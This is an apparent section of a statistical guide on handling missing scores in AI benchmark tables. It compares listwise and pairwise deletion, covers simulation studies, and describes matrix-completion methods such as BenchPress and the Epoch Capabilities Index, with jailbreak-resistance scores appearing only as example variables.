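The table below gives large-sample standard errors for both coefficients, with β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, σ² = 0.5, and variance 1 for each predictor.

| Correlation between predictors | Either coefficient, listwise | Reasoning coefficient, pairwise | Jailbreak coefficient, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.109 |
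| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.514 | 0.516 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the better deletion rule differs between two coefficients in the same regression. Pairwise deletion cuts the standard error by at most 13% in this table, but more than doubles it at a correlation of 0.9.

Safety analysts often want the coefficient on the sparse safety benchmark, since they already have plenty of capability scores, and this favours listwise deletion. If they only want to adjust for jailbreak resistance while studying the effect of reasoning, pairwise deletion is worth considering, provided the two scores are weakly correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two-factor result suggests that many capability benchmarks are too closely correlated for pairwise deletion. A safety benchmark could be an exception if it is only weakly correlated with both factors.

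Listwise deletion can do better than pairwise deletion when the correlation between predictors is low as well as when it is high. Xu and colleagues point out that an analyst can lower the correlation between two predictors by giving the sparse one more independent variation. If its coefficient stays the same, the sparse predictor then explains more of the outcome, which can make listwise deletion better. They also show that heavier-tailed scores favour listwise deletion, because a few extreme systems make the mismatches between entries larger.

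Adding predictors also helps listwise deletion, as long as the extra ones don't reduce the number of systems with complete scores. Suppose all the predictors except the one of interest are missing scores for the same systems, and all the predictors have equal variances and the same positive correlation with one another. The correlation above which listwise deletion always does better falls from 0.71 with two predictors to 0.64 with three and 0.55 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of predictors grows.

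Maximum likelihood would use the extra systems better than either deletion rule. If the scores are normal and the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, its large-sample standard errors in the same example are 0.095 for the reasoning coefficient and 0.103 for the jailbreak coefficient, both below the listwise figure of 0.115. As in the comparison of two systems' averages, the loss of precision comes from weighting the extra runs badly. The gain for the jailbreak coefficient depends heavily on the normality assumption, because it comes from the spread of agent-safety scores among systems with no jailbreak score.

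### Gaps in every column

Most public tables have gaps in the outcome and in all the predictors, so neither of the simple orderings applies. An analyst can still compare the two variances by putting the numbers of overlapping systems into Q. For example, suppose that in a regression of a jailbreak score on reasoning and coding, the three covariances are computed from 40, 30 and 25 systems, and 12 systems have all three scores. If every system in the table has at least two of the three scores, there are 71 systems in all. The coefficients and variances are the same as in the previous example.

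If the predictors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the reasoning coefficient is then 0.16 with pairwise deletion and 0.20 with listwise deletion. At a correlation of 0.5, they are nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.24. At 0.7, pairwise deletion is clearly worse, at 0.37 against 0.29. So using all 71 systems can give a less precise estimate than using only the 12 with complete scores. These figures come from large-sample formulas, which understate the standard errors for both methods with so few systems.

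Gu and Matloff argue that pairwise deletion can perform better than complete-case analysis and multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values. The uncorrelated case above fits their claim about complete-case analysis. Pairwise deletion can help most when few systems have all their scores and the predictors measure different things.

### When only the outcome has gaps

In many benchmark tables, the capability columns are mostly complete but the safety column has many missing scores. If the safety score is the outcome, systems without it can't improve the estimate of how it depends on the capability scores, because they only show how the capability scores are distributed. Allison (2014), in *Listwise Deletion*, notes that listwise deletion is equivalent to maximum likelihood in this case, provided the outcome is missing at random.

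This equivalence holds for the columns in the regression. If the table also has a second jailbreak benchmark with better coverage, an analyst could use it to predict the missing outcomes, much as A's extra runs improved B's average through regression adjustment.

Pairwise deletion does use the systems without an outcome, and this makes the estimate worse. Suppose N systems have a reasoning score and m of them also have a jailbreak score, which is now the outcome. The pairwise slope is

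b̂ = Cov(x, y over the m systems)/Var(x over all N systems)

The covariance in the numerator of the slope estimate equals the true slope b times the variance of x over the m systems, plus noise from the errors. Listwise deletion divides this covariance by the same variance, which leaves b plus noise. Pairwise deletion divides it by the variance of x over the full set, so the estimate is b times the ratio of the first variance to the second, plus noise. If the variance is 1.3 over the m systems and 1 over the full set, a true slope of 0.8 becomes 1.04 before noise.

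For a normally distributed predictor with variance 1, the two large-sample variances are

Var(listwise) = σ²/m

Var(pairwise) = σ²/m + 2b²(1/m − 1/N)

With b = 0.8, σ² = 0.36, m = 20 and N = 80, the listwise variance is 0.018, which gives a standard error of 0.13. Pairwise deletion, which also uses the other 60 reasoning scores, adds 0.048 to the variance and nearly doubles the standard error, to 0.26. Collecting reasoning scores for ever more systems without testing more systems for jailbreaks would raise the pairwise standard error towards 0.29.

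The extra variance is never negative, so pairwise deletion cannot be more precise than listwise deletion here. The same is true with several predictors, provided only the outcome has gaps. If b is zero, the two rules are equally precise in large samples, but pairwise deletion loses more precision as the relationship the analyst is measuring gets stronger.

Tarpey, Ogden and colleagues (2014), in *A Paradoxical Result in Estimating Regression Coefficients*, found a related effect in randomised experiments. Pooling baseline measurements across treatment groups made the estimated slope less precise, even though random assignment gives the groups the same distribution of those measurements. Xu and colleagues also cite the paper for the point that least squares can be better than an estimator that uses the predictors' true covariance matrix. In the example here, using the true matrix corresponds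 to having unlimited reasoning scores, where the standard error is 0.29.

The standard error here depends on the version of pairwise deletion. If software computes the correlation from only the 20 systems with both scores, then converts it to a slope using the standard deviation of all 80 reasoning scores, it adds only a quarter as much variance. The standard error is then 0.17, which is still above the 0.13 from listwise deletion.

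Ordinary regression software can also report the wrong standard error for pairwise deletion, because it uses a single sample size. If the analyst enters 80, the usual formula gives 0.07. Entering 20 gives 0.13, which is still only half the correct figure. Allison prefers listwise deletion partly for this reason, since its standard errors reflect the number of systems used. An analyst can avoid this error in pairwise deletion by using the formula with Q, but the extra variance would remain.

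If scores are missing at random (MAR), listwise deletion estimates the slope correctly here, but pairwise deletion may not. If an evaluator runs the jailbreak benchmark only on systems with high reasoning scores, those systems will usually have a narrower spread of reasoning scores than the full set, and the pairwise slope will be too small even in a very large table.

### Impossible covariance matrices

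In a complete table, any weighted sum of columns has a variance of zero or more, because the analyst could calculate the sum for each system and measure its spread. A covariance matrix with this property is positive semidefinite. It is positive definite if the variance is above zero whenever at least one weight is nonzero. Pairwise deletion can produce a matrix that is not positive semidefinite, because different entries can come from different sets of systems.

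Suppose an analyst standardises three benchmarks to have variance 1 and finds these pairwise correlations:

| | Reasoning | Coding | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

The three correlations cannot all hold together, although each is possible alone. If reasoning has a correlation of 0.9 with coding and 0.8 with the jailbreak score, the correlation between coding and the jailbreak score must be between 0.46 and 0.98. The matrix has a determinant of −0.108, and a valid covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

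Regression software can still return coefficients. Regressing the jailbreak score on the other two gives 2.79 for reasoning and −2.21 for coding, but the regression appears to explain 157% of the variance in jailbreak scores, which leaves an impossible error variance of −0.57. The coefficients are large because the correlations came from different systems and are inconsistent with each other. An analyst who looked only at the coefficients might conclude that systems that are better at coding are much easier to jailbreak at a given level of reasoning.

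The problem is worse when it affects the predictors' own matrix, S_x. Suppose the first of three predictors has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the other two, those two have a correlation of 0.46 with each other, and all three have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. The determinant of S_x is then just above zero, and the coefficient on the first predictor is −81. Lowering the 0.46 to 0.45 makes the determinant slightly negative and changes that coefficient to +15. Once the determinant is negative, the formula still gives coefficients, but no coefficients minimise the apparent error variance, because it can be made arbitrarily negative.

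In the version of pairwise deletion that Xu and colleagues analyse, the correlation between two benchmarks can exceed 1. The variances are calculated from all available scores, but the covariance only from systems with both scores. If those systems' scores happen to be more spread out than the rest, the covariance can be too large for the variances. Calculating the variances from the same systems as the covariance prevents this, but Wolfe and colleagues point out that the resulting matrix for three or more benchmarks can still fail to be positive definite.

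Van Praag and colleagues showed that, under MCAR, the probability that the matrix is positive definite approaches 1 as the number of systems grows. Benchmark tables often have only a few dozen systems behind each matrix entry, and their capability scores tend to be closely correlated, so smaller errors can keep the matrix from being positive definite.

Wolfe and colleagues did not think the guarantee of a valid matrix was a strong reason to prefer listwise deletion. They argued that a correlation above 1 can be a sign that the scores are not missing at random, whereas listwise deletion gives a plausible answer whether or not they are. This sign is hard to interpret in a small table, where chance alone can produce an invalid matrix.

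Some software replaces an impossible matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one. This removes the negative variances but usually leaves some combination of benchmarks with zero variance. If that combination involves only predictors, S_x has no inverse. The analyst then has to adjust the matrix further, and the coefficients can depend more on the size of that adjustment than on the scores.

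## Simulation studies of the two deletion rules

Three simulation studies gave conflicting results about which rule produces more precise regression coefficients, long before Xu and colleagues compared the two rules mathematically. In a simulation study, the researcher generates a table using known coefficients, deletes some of the entries, applies both rules and repeats this many times. For each rule, the average of the estimates shows any bias, and their spread shows its precision. Each case in these tables is a simulated observation, often modelled on a survey respondent, and plays the same role as a system in a benchmark regression.

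### Three conflicting results

Glasser (1964) concluded that pairwise deletion is generally better when two predictors correlate below about 0.58. This figure probably reflects Glasser's faulty variance formula, which left out the true coefficients. If both coefficients are zero and each predictor lacks a small random share of its scores, the two rules have the same large-sample variance at a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Nonzero coefficients add variance to the pairwise estimates but not the listwise ones, so the real limit for preferring pairwise deletion is usually lower. More missing scores raise the limit, which reaches 0.71 when both coefficients are zero and half of each predictor's scores are missing independently.

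According to Xu and colleagues, Haitovsky (1968) simulated nine scenarios and judged listwise deletion better in almost all of them. They cite it as one of several simulation studies showing that pairwise deletion does much worse than listwise deletion when the predictors are highly correlated but can do better when they are weakly correlated.

Kim and Curry (1977), in *The Treatment of Missing Data in Multivariate Analysis*, found the reverse, with pairwise deletion doing better in all their results. They argued that their settings were more typical of sociology, and took their correlations from Blau and Duncan's 1967 book *The American Occupational Structure*. One regression predicted a person's education from the father's education and occupational status, two predictors with a correlation of 0.516. Kim and Curry deleted 10% of each predictor's values at random.

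For decades afterwards, researchers cited these papers as evidence that the question was still open.

### Rerunning Kim and Curry's regression

Xu and colleagues reran the education regression with 1,000 simulated people in each table. The true coefficients were 0.310 for father's education and 0.279 for father's occupation, and the predictors and the error each had a variance of 1. They first deleted 10% of each predictor's values, as Kim and Curry had, and then deleted values from only one predictor at a time. The table below compares the variance of the father's education coefficient under pairwise deletion with its variance under listwise deletion.

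| Father's education missing | Father's occupation missing | Pairwise variance compared with listwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% lower |
| 10% | None | 4% higher |
| 20% | None | 8% higher |
| None | 10% | 4% lower |
| None | 20% | 10% lower |

Kim and Curry's finding holds up, but pairwise deletion's advantage is small. A 3% lower variance means a standard error only about 1.5% lower, and the large-sample formula gives a variance reduction of 2%. For estimating the coefficient on father's education, missing values for father's occupation favour pairwise deletion, while missing values for father's education favour listwise deletion. Kim and Curry's design had both kinds of missing values, and the first effect was slightly larger.

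Xu and colleagues argued that Glasser, as well as Kim and Curry, had misread their own results as showing that pairwise deletion is better whenever the predictors are weakly correlated. To test this claim, Xu and colleagues kept father's education complete, deleted 10% of the values for father's occupation, and varied the correlation between the two. In one set of simulations they changed the covariance and kept both variances at 1. In another they kept the covariance at 0.516 and changed the variance of father's occupation. The percentages again compare the variance of the education coefficient under pairwise deletion with its variance under listwise deletion.

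| Correlation | Covariance changed | Variance of father's occupation changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% higher | 37% higher |
| 0.7 | 3% higher | 2% higher |
| 0.5 | 5% lower | 5% lower |
| 0.3 | 7% lower | 5% lower |
| 0.1 | 8% lower | 13% higher |

The two columns nearly agree in every row but the last. There, the variance of father's occupation has to rise to 26.6 to lower the correlation to 0.1 without changing the covariance. The coefficient is still 0.279, so father's occupation accounts for about twice as much of the variance in the outcome as the error does, which favours listwise deletion.

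Increasing the coefficient on father's occupation had a similar effect. With the original correlation, doubling it removed the pairwise advantage, and quadrupling it made the pairwise variance 17% higher than the listwise variance. Changing the coefficient on father's education made no difference, because that predictor had no missing values. Reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.01 made the estimates from both rules far more precise, but the pairwise variance was then more than twice the listwise variance.

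Much of the early disagreement therefore probably came from using different tables. In the education regression, the predictors were moderately correlated and, in Xu and colleagues' setup, explained only 21% of the variance in the outcome. With a much stronger correlation or a much better fit, listwise deletion would have done better.

### Gaps that depend on the predictors

The simulations described so far deleted scores without regard to their values. Brockmeier, Kromrey and Hogarty (2003), in *Nonrandomly Missing Data in Multiple Regression Analysis*, instead made high values of each predictor more likely to be missing. They based their simulated data on a survey of teachers' views of computers and classroom technology. In one set of simulations, the two predictors had a correlation of 0.33 and explained 50% of the variance in the outcome. In the other, they had a correlation of 0.12 and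 explained 25%.

Each table had 50, 100 or 200 cases. Between 10% and 60% of the cases were missing a value for one of the two predictors, split equally between them, and no case was missing both. In most conditions, between 60% and 90% of the deleted values came from above the predictor's median. The outcome was always complete. For every condition, the researchers generated 5,000 samples and compared the estimates with those from the complete tables.

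Bias is given in units of the standard deviation that the estimate had with complete data. Averaged over all conditions for each population, neither rule's bias was above 0.10 for either standardised coefficient (calculated with every variable's variance set to 1) or for R², the share of outcome variance explained. Some conditions produced larger errors. When 90% of the missing values came from the upper part of the distribution, the average bias in the second coefficient was 0.18 under pairwise deletion and −0.07 under listwise deletion.

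Pairwise deletion was more precise than listwise deletion throughout. The table below gives the standard deviation of the first coefficient divided by its standard deviation with complete data.

| Cases with a gap | Listwise deletion | Pairwise deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.63 | 1.33 |

The listwise figures are close to what the loss of cases alone would produce. For example, keeping 40% of the cases should multiply the standard deviation by 1/√0.4, or 1.58. Pairwise deletion loses less precision because each predictor still has 70% of its values when 60% of cases are incomplete. This gain outweighs its larger bias. In units of the complete-data variance, a bias of 0.18 adds about 0.03 to the squared error, while the lower variance with 60% of cases incomplete subtracts about 0.9.

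Pairwise deletion's advantage also held in small tables. With 50 cases, the average multiples for the first coefficient were 1.33 for listwise deletion and 1.19 for pairwise deletion. Maximum likelihood did slightly better still, at 1.16.

An earlier study, *Systematically Missing Data and Multiple Regression Analysis* (Brockmeier, Kromrey and Hines, 1998), used more closely correlated predictors and got a less favourable result for pairwise deletion. Its correlations came from research on pupils' mathematics achievement and motivation. The two predictors, belief in one's own mathematical ability and interest in the subject, correlated at 0.58 among sixth-graders and 0.70 among ninth-graders. The researchers drew 1,000 samples for each condition and counted how often the average estimate was more than 0.3 standard deviations from its complete-data value.

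| Estimate | Listwise deletion | Pairwise deletion |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 22.5% of conditions | 8.9% of conditions |
| First coefficient | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Second coefficient | 2.1% | 22.1% |

Pairwise deletion estimated R² more reliably than listwise deletion but was less reliable for the coefficients, so the better rule depends on whether the analyst wants to know how well the predictors jointly predict the outcome or what each contributes. Most of the large errors came from tables with 50% or 60% of values missing. In the 2003 study, which used weaker correlations, only 7% of conditions gave a pairwise bias above 0.3 for the second coefficient. The weaker correlations are one likely reason for the difference, but the two studies also differed in where values were missing.

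Both studies deleted high values, whereas a developer is more likely to withhold low ones. The results also apply when low predictor scores tend to be missing, because the simulated scores were normally distributed. Reversing the sign of every variable turns missing high scores into missing low scores and leaves the coefficients and R² unchanged.

They don't describe what happens when the outcome affects which scores are missing. Listwise deletion can handle missing predictors here because the gaps depend only on the predictors. Among systems with the same reasoning and jailbreak scores, those that remain have the same average agent-safety score as those that were dropped. *Evaluating Missing Data Imputation Strategies for Environmental Mixture Models*, a simulation study of ways to fill in gaps, also states that listwise regression coefficients stay unbiased if missingness depends only on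 the predictors in the regression. Standardised coefficients and R² can still shift, because they also depend on how spread out the remaining scores are.

### How closely these settings resemble benchmark tables

Benchmark tables tend to have few systems, strong correlations and mostly empty cells. Each simulation has some of these features, but none has all three. The highest correlation that Xu and colleagues simulated, 0.9, is plausible for two similar capability benchmarks, but their tables had 1,000 cases. The 2003 study by Brockmeier and colleagues had as few as 50 cases, closer to the 84 systems in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's trimmed table. But its predictors were weakly correlated, and at most 30% of either predictor's values were missing, whereas 77% of all cells in the trimmed table are empty.

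The large-sample formula roughly predicts the results for a table that combined these features. The table below applies it to Kim and Curry's regression with the same coefficients, assuming that no outcome values are missing and that gaps in one predictor are independent of gaps in the other. Each figure is the first coefficient's standard error under pairwise deletion divided by its standard error under listwise deletion, so a figure below 1 favours pairwise deletion.

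| Correlation between predictors | Outcome variance explained | 10% of each predictor missing | 50% missing | 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 21% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.52 | 90% | 1.23 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 0.90 | 25% | 1.34 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 2.30 | 3.57 | 3.07 |

In the first row, pairwise deletion compares much better with listwise deletion when the table is emptier, because few cases have both predictors. Kim and Curry's simulation, which used a 10% deletion rate, therefore understated how much pairwise deletion can help in a sparse table with a weak fit. But if the same two predictors explained 90% of the outcome, listwise deletion would have the smaller standard error at all three rates, even though the correlation is only moderate.

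A regression of one capability score on two others probably belongs near the bottom of this table, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors account for most of the variation between systems. A safety score that capability scores predict poorly could belong in the first row if the predictors are also only moderately correlated. Before choosing pairwise deletion, an analyst should use the systems with complete scores to check the correlation between the predictors and how well the regression fits.

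That check may be impossible in a very sparse table. If each of 84 systems had a 25% chance of having each of two predictor scores, and those chances were independent, only about five systems would have both. Listwise deletion would then estimate two coefficients and an intercept from five systems. The ratio in the table would still favour one rule, but both estimates would be unreliable.

The formula is also less reliable in small tables. Xu and colleagues tested it on sample sizes from 50 to 250, with 10% of each predictor missing. It closely matched the simulated variance above about 150 cases, both for normal scores and for a heavier-tailed distribution. It was less accurate when some variables had much heavier tails than others, which could easily happen in a table where most systems score near 100% on one benchmark but vary widely on another.

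Real gaps also overlap in ways the simulations don't reproduce. Popular systems tend to have scores on the same popular benchmarks, so systems that lack one score often lack others too. If the gaps in two predictors coincided exactly, and the outcome was complete, both rules would use the same systems and give the same coefficients. In the 2003 simulations, by contrast, no case lacked both predictors. For a given number of gaps, this leaves listwise deletion with the fewest cases and pairwise deletion with the most extra data.

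None of these studies tests the deletion rules on a comparison of two systems' averages, where the cases are benchmarks. They also do not simulate outcomes that are more likely to be missing because their values are poor, as happens when a developer withholds a bad jailbreak result. The remaining systems are then unusually safe for their capability scores, so even listwise deletion can give biased coefficients, and adding more systems would not remove the bias.

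## Experiments that hide known scores in AI benchmark tables

An analyst can use every available score, without listwise or pairwise deletion, by fitting one statistical model to all the filled cells and using it to predict the empty ones. Researchers have tested this on real AI benchmark tables by hiding known scores and measuring how close the model's predictions were.

### The additive model

The simplest such model splits each score into level, difficulty and residual, as in the worked table:

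y_ij = a_i + d_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is the score of system i on benchmark j, a_i is the system's level, d_j is higher for easier benchmarks, and e_ij is the residual. The analyst chooses the values of a_i and d_j that minimise the sum of squared residuals over the filled cells. Every residual in the worked table is zero, so the fit recovers the four missing scores exactly from the eleven available ones and gives the true averages of 75, 73 and 70.

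A system's available-case average is the sum of its level, the average difficulty d_j of the benchmarks it has scores on, and the average of its residuals. The difficulty term caused the wrong ranking in the worked table, and least squares estimates and removes it. The estimated difference between two systems is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The weights depend only on which scores are observed, and they make the difficulties cancel. The estimate is therefore right on average if the residuals of the observed scores average zero, given which scores are missing.

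Coverage can be very uneven without breaking this condition. Weak systems can lack scores on all the hard tests, and popular systems can have five times as many scores as obscure ones. The scores don't have to be missing at random in Rubin's sense, because coverage can depend on a system's true level, which nobody observes. But the estimate goes wrong if coverage depends on the residuals, for instance if developers publish a score only when it is higher than the system's level and the benchmark's difficulty predict.

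Unmatched runs add nothing to such a model when there are only two systems, but they become useful when runs on other systems show how hard the unshared benchmarks are. Suppose A and B have ten scores each, with no benchmark in common, and as before the standard deviation is 10 and the correlation is 0.9. If one other system has scores on all twenty benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 2.0 points. With ten such systems it falls to 1.48, almost as low as the 1.41 from a direct comparison on ten shared benchmarks.

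The additive model can compare two systems only if a chain of runs links them. If one group of systems has scores only on benchmarks that no other system was run on, adding 10 points to all their levels and subtracting 10 from those benchmarks' d_j leaves every fitted score unchanged, so the data can't show whether that group is better than the others. In Every Eval Ever, the model could compare many of the pairs that share no benchmark through other systems, but a long chain with few runs at each link gives a noisy estimate.

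### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The additive model assumes that the gap between two systems is the same on every benchmark, apart from residuals. That fails on easy tests, where both systems score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a curve instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one capability number per system, and works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from systems that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

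score_ij = 1/(1 + exp(−α_j(C_i − D_j)))

C_i is the system's capability and D_j is the benchmark's difficulty. A system scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α_j sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With a slope of 2, two systems half a unit apart in capability differ by 24 points on a benchmark whose difficulty is midway between their capabilities, but by less than 2 points on a benchmark two units easier.

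Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so 19% of the table was filled. They first dropped every system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the remaining systems would link the benchmarks better. They then used least squares with a small penalty on large parameter values. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the fitted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

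The fitted scores explained on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Those figures may be too high, because Ho and colleagues calculated them from the same scores they used to fit the formula. A better test compared the index with time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the systems and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check, the median was 62%. Six did better than the index, but none of those had more than 13 data points.

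Few systems do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes the index's estimates of difficulty too high for new benchmarks.

The residuals also follow a pattern. Some Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini systems tended to show the opposite pattern. A single capability number can't describe this specialisation. It also couldn't describe safety separately from capability, so an analyst who added a jailbreak column to the index would be assuming that, apart from the residual, equally capable systems are equally hard to jailbreak.

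### Low-rank completion and BenchPress

Low-rank completion allows systems to differ in more than one way. It adds products to the additive model, each of which multiplies a trait of the system by the benchmark's dependence on that trait. With two products, the model is

x_ij = μ + a_i + d_j + u_i1v_j1 + u_i2v_j2 + e_ij

where μ is the overall average and the number of products is called the rank. BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their table of 84 systems and 133 benchmarks, has this form. It converts each percentage to log odds, log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then rescales every benchmark to the same mean and variance, fits the model to the filled cells with a penalty on large values, and converts the predictions back to points.

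Listwise deletion would leave only one of the table's complete blocks, each of which holds just a few percent of its 2,604 scores.

| Benchmarks | Systems with all scores | Scores kept | Share of all scores | Variance explained by first factor | By first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 168 | 6.5% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 77 | 3.0% | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 2.7% | 86.5% | 95.0% |
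| 13 | 6 | 78 | 3.0% | 89.6% | 95.9% |

One factor therefore accounts for most of the differences between systems in every block. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret it as general capability. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 systems on 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance. The second factor separates coding and tests of very long inputs from web search and competition mathematics, and doesn't rank systems by strength.

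The smaller blocks slightly exaggerate how much of the variance two factors explain. Six systems can differ in at most five independent directions once each benchmark's average is subtracted, so two factors would explain a good share of the variance even in random numbers. The experiments with hidden scores are better evidence for two factors, because prediction error was lowest at rank 2. On the log-odds scale, rank 2 also had the lowest error when Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the 17 newest systems as a group.

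The main experiment hid half of each system's known scores at random and predicted them from the other half and all the other systems' scores. Ten random repetitions produced about 20,000 predictions.

| Method | Median error in points | Hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | about 10 | 100% |
| Benchmark's average, adjusted for the system's overall strength | about 8 | 100% |
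| Separate regressions on closely related benchmarks | 4.6 | 84% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

The separate regressions are close to pairwise deletion. Each one predicts a benchmark from a single other benchmark, using all the systems with both scores, and the method averages the predictions. Because it never puts several predictors into one regression, it avoids the impossible covariance matrices described earlier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this design because many pairs of benchmarks shared only 5 to 12 systems. The method was as accurate as BenchPress on the hidden scores it could predict, but it made no prediction for about one in six.

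They also tested a method that needs a well-filled block of benchmarks to start from. It started with the eight benchmarks that had the most scores, filled the remaining gaps in those, and had a median error of 5.9 points. So on this table, using all the scores gave better predictions than concentrating on the best-covered benchmarks.

A median error of 4.6 points is small for a prediction made without running the benchmark. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical error varied about fortyfold between systems. Many comparisons between leading systems also depend on gaps smaller than 4.6 points. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled the hidden cells with predictions and compared pairs of systems on the same benchmark, 84% of pairs came out in the right order. Among pairs at least 5 points apart, 92% did.

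Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how many runs a new system needs before its other scores become predictable. For each of 27 systems, they fitted BenchPress only to systems released earlier and then revealed some of the new system's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on the scores that stayed hidden, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a system with 25 known scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero.

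Deleting poorly covered systems and benchmarks also seemed to help. With almost no filtering, 7.6% of the cells were filled and the median error was 4.9 points. With a strict filter, 47.6% were filled and the error fell to 3.8 points. But the researchers tested each version on its own remaining scores, so the strict filter also removed the cells that were probably hardest to predict from the test. An updated table from August 2026, with 129 systems, 253 benchmarks and 15.0% of cells filled, had an error of 4.4 points.

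### Why safety scores may be harder to recover

Only one of the 133 benchmarks, Safety from the OLMES evaluation suite, is labelled as a safety benchmark. Its connection to the general-capability factor was positive but among the five weakest. The researchers estimated these connections after filling in the whole table with the two-factor model, so the filled-in scores may have made Safety look more closely tied to capability than it is.

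Correlations computed only from published scores show the same pattern. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that best predicted it, among those with scores for at least five of the same systems. The median of these best correlations was 0.97, and 127 of the 132 benchmarks with enough overlap had a best correlation of at least 0.85. Safety had the lowest best correlation, 0.62, with the programming test HumanEval.

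The 0.97 correlation is partly a result of picking the best match from many small samples. If a benchmark shared only five systems with each of about 110 unrelated benchmarks, and scores were normally distributed, its highest correlation would reach 0.97 half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about two very different benchmarks, one on office work and one on web search, that correlated at 0.99 across five leading systems. Many pairs share more than five systems, so chance can't explain the whole pattern. But picking the best match also inflates the safety figure, and the true correlation may be below 0.62.

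Even with a correlation of 0.62, capability scores are poor predictors of a missing safety score. They leave 61% of the variance unexplained and reduce the typical error by only 22%, compared with 76% for a correlation of 0.97. More capability runs would estimate a system's general level more precisely but would do little to help predict its missing safety score. An analyst would learn more by running the safety benchmark itself.

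Filling in the missing scores anyway is also risky. A model with one or two factors predicts a good safety score for a capable system if capable systems usually have one. If the system is unusually easy to jailbreak, that difference is in the residual, which the model predicts to be zero. The filled-in table would then overstate the safety of the systems that an evaluator most needs to find. One column is limited evidence about safety benchmarks in general, though, and a second jailbreak test might predict the first much better than any coding test does.

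### Rankings after scores go missing

Some users of a benchmark table only need the order of the systems. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, the 2023 paper that turns scores into ranks, tested how well that order holds when scores are missing. The researchers randomly removed scores from complete or nearly complete results for four collections of language tasks (GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM), then compared each method's ranking with the one it gave before the deletions.

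They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. When between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing, τ was more than 0.10 higher for the rank-based method than for available-case averages, so at least 5 percentage points fewer pairs were in the opposite order.

This measures stability, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. The two methods often disagreed. Their τ was only 0.17 on GLUE and 0.36 on GEM, and they picked the same top system in 10% of the GLUE rankings and 52% of the GEM rankings. The tasks also used different scales, and GEM included a system's vocabulary size, which can dominate an ordinary average. Some of the advantage probably came from ranks being unaffected by scale, which would matter less in a table where every score is a percentage. The study didn't test shared benchmarks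 or an additive model, both of which would have been stronger competitors than available-case averages.

### Predicting answers within a benchmark

The same idea works for individual prompts. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, built tables with a row for each system and a column for each prompt. Older systems had answers to most prompts, while the new systems had answered only a random sample. Matrix completion predicted the rest, and the researchers then corrected the predictions with the answers they had:

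estimate = average prediction over all prompts + average of (actual − predicted) over the answered prompts

For example, suppose a new system answers 100 of 1,000 prompts and averages 80 on them. Its predicted scores average 82 over all 1,000 prompts and 85 over the 100 it answered, so the predictions are 5 points too high on those 100. Subtracting 5 from 82 gives a corrected estimate of 77. Filling the blanks with predictions and averaging would give 81.5.

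The correction makes the estimate unbiased in large samples even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it less precise. It is a version of the regression adjustment described earlier that uses predictions from many systems instead of a single comparison system. When Fisch and colleagues predicted the new systems' answers to a prompt, they left those answers out of the fit so that they could check the predictions against data the fit had not used.

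The tests used five datasets, covering instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge, sourced question answering, translation and software repair. When the new system had answered few of the prompts, the method's confidence interval for the system's average score was more than 20% narrower than the usual one. The method needed about 45% of the answers to match the precision of the ordinary average with 60%. Its intervals contained the true value close to the intended 90% of the time, but intervals from simply filling in the missing scores did not.

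The interval for the gap between two new systems was more than 30% narrower than when each system answered its own random sample of prompts. Part of that gain came from giving both systems the same prompts, since ordinary paired comparison also did better than this baseline. The best results combined pairing with the predictions. An evaluator who can choose which cells to fill should therefore start by giving the systems the same prompts.

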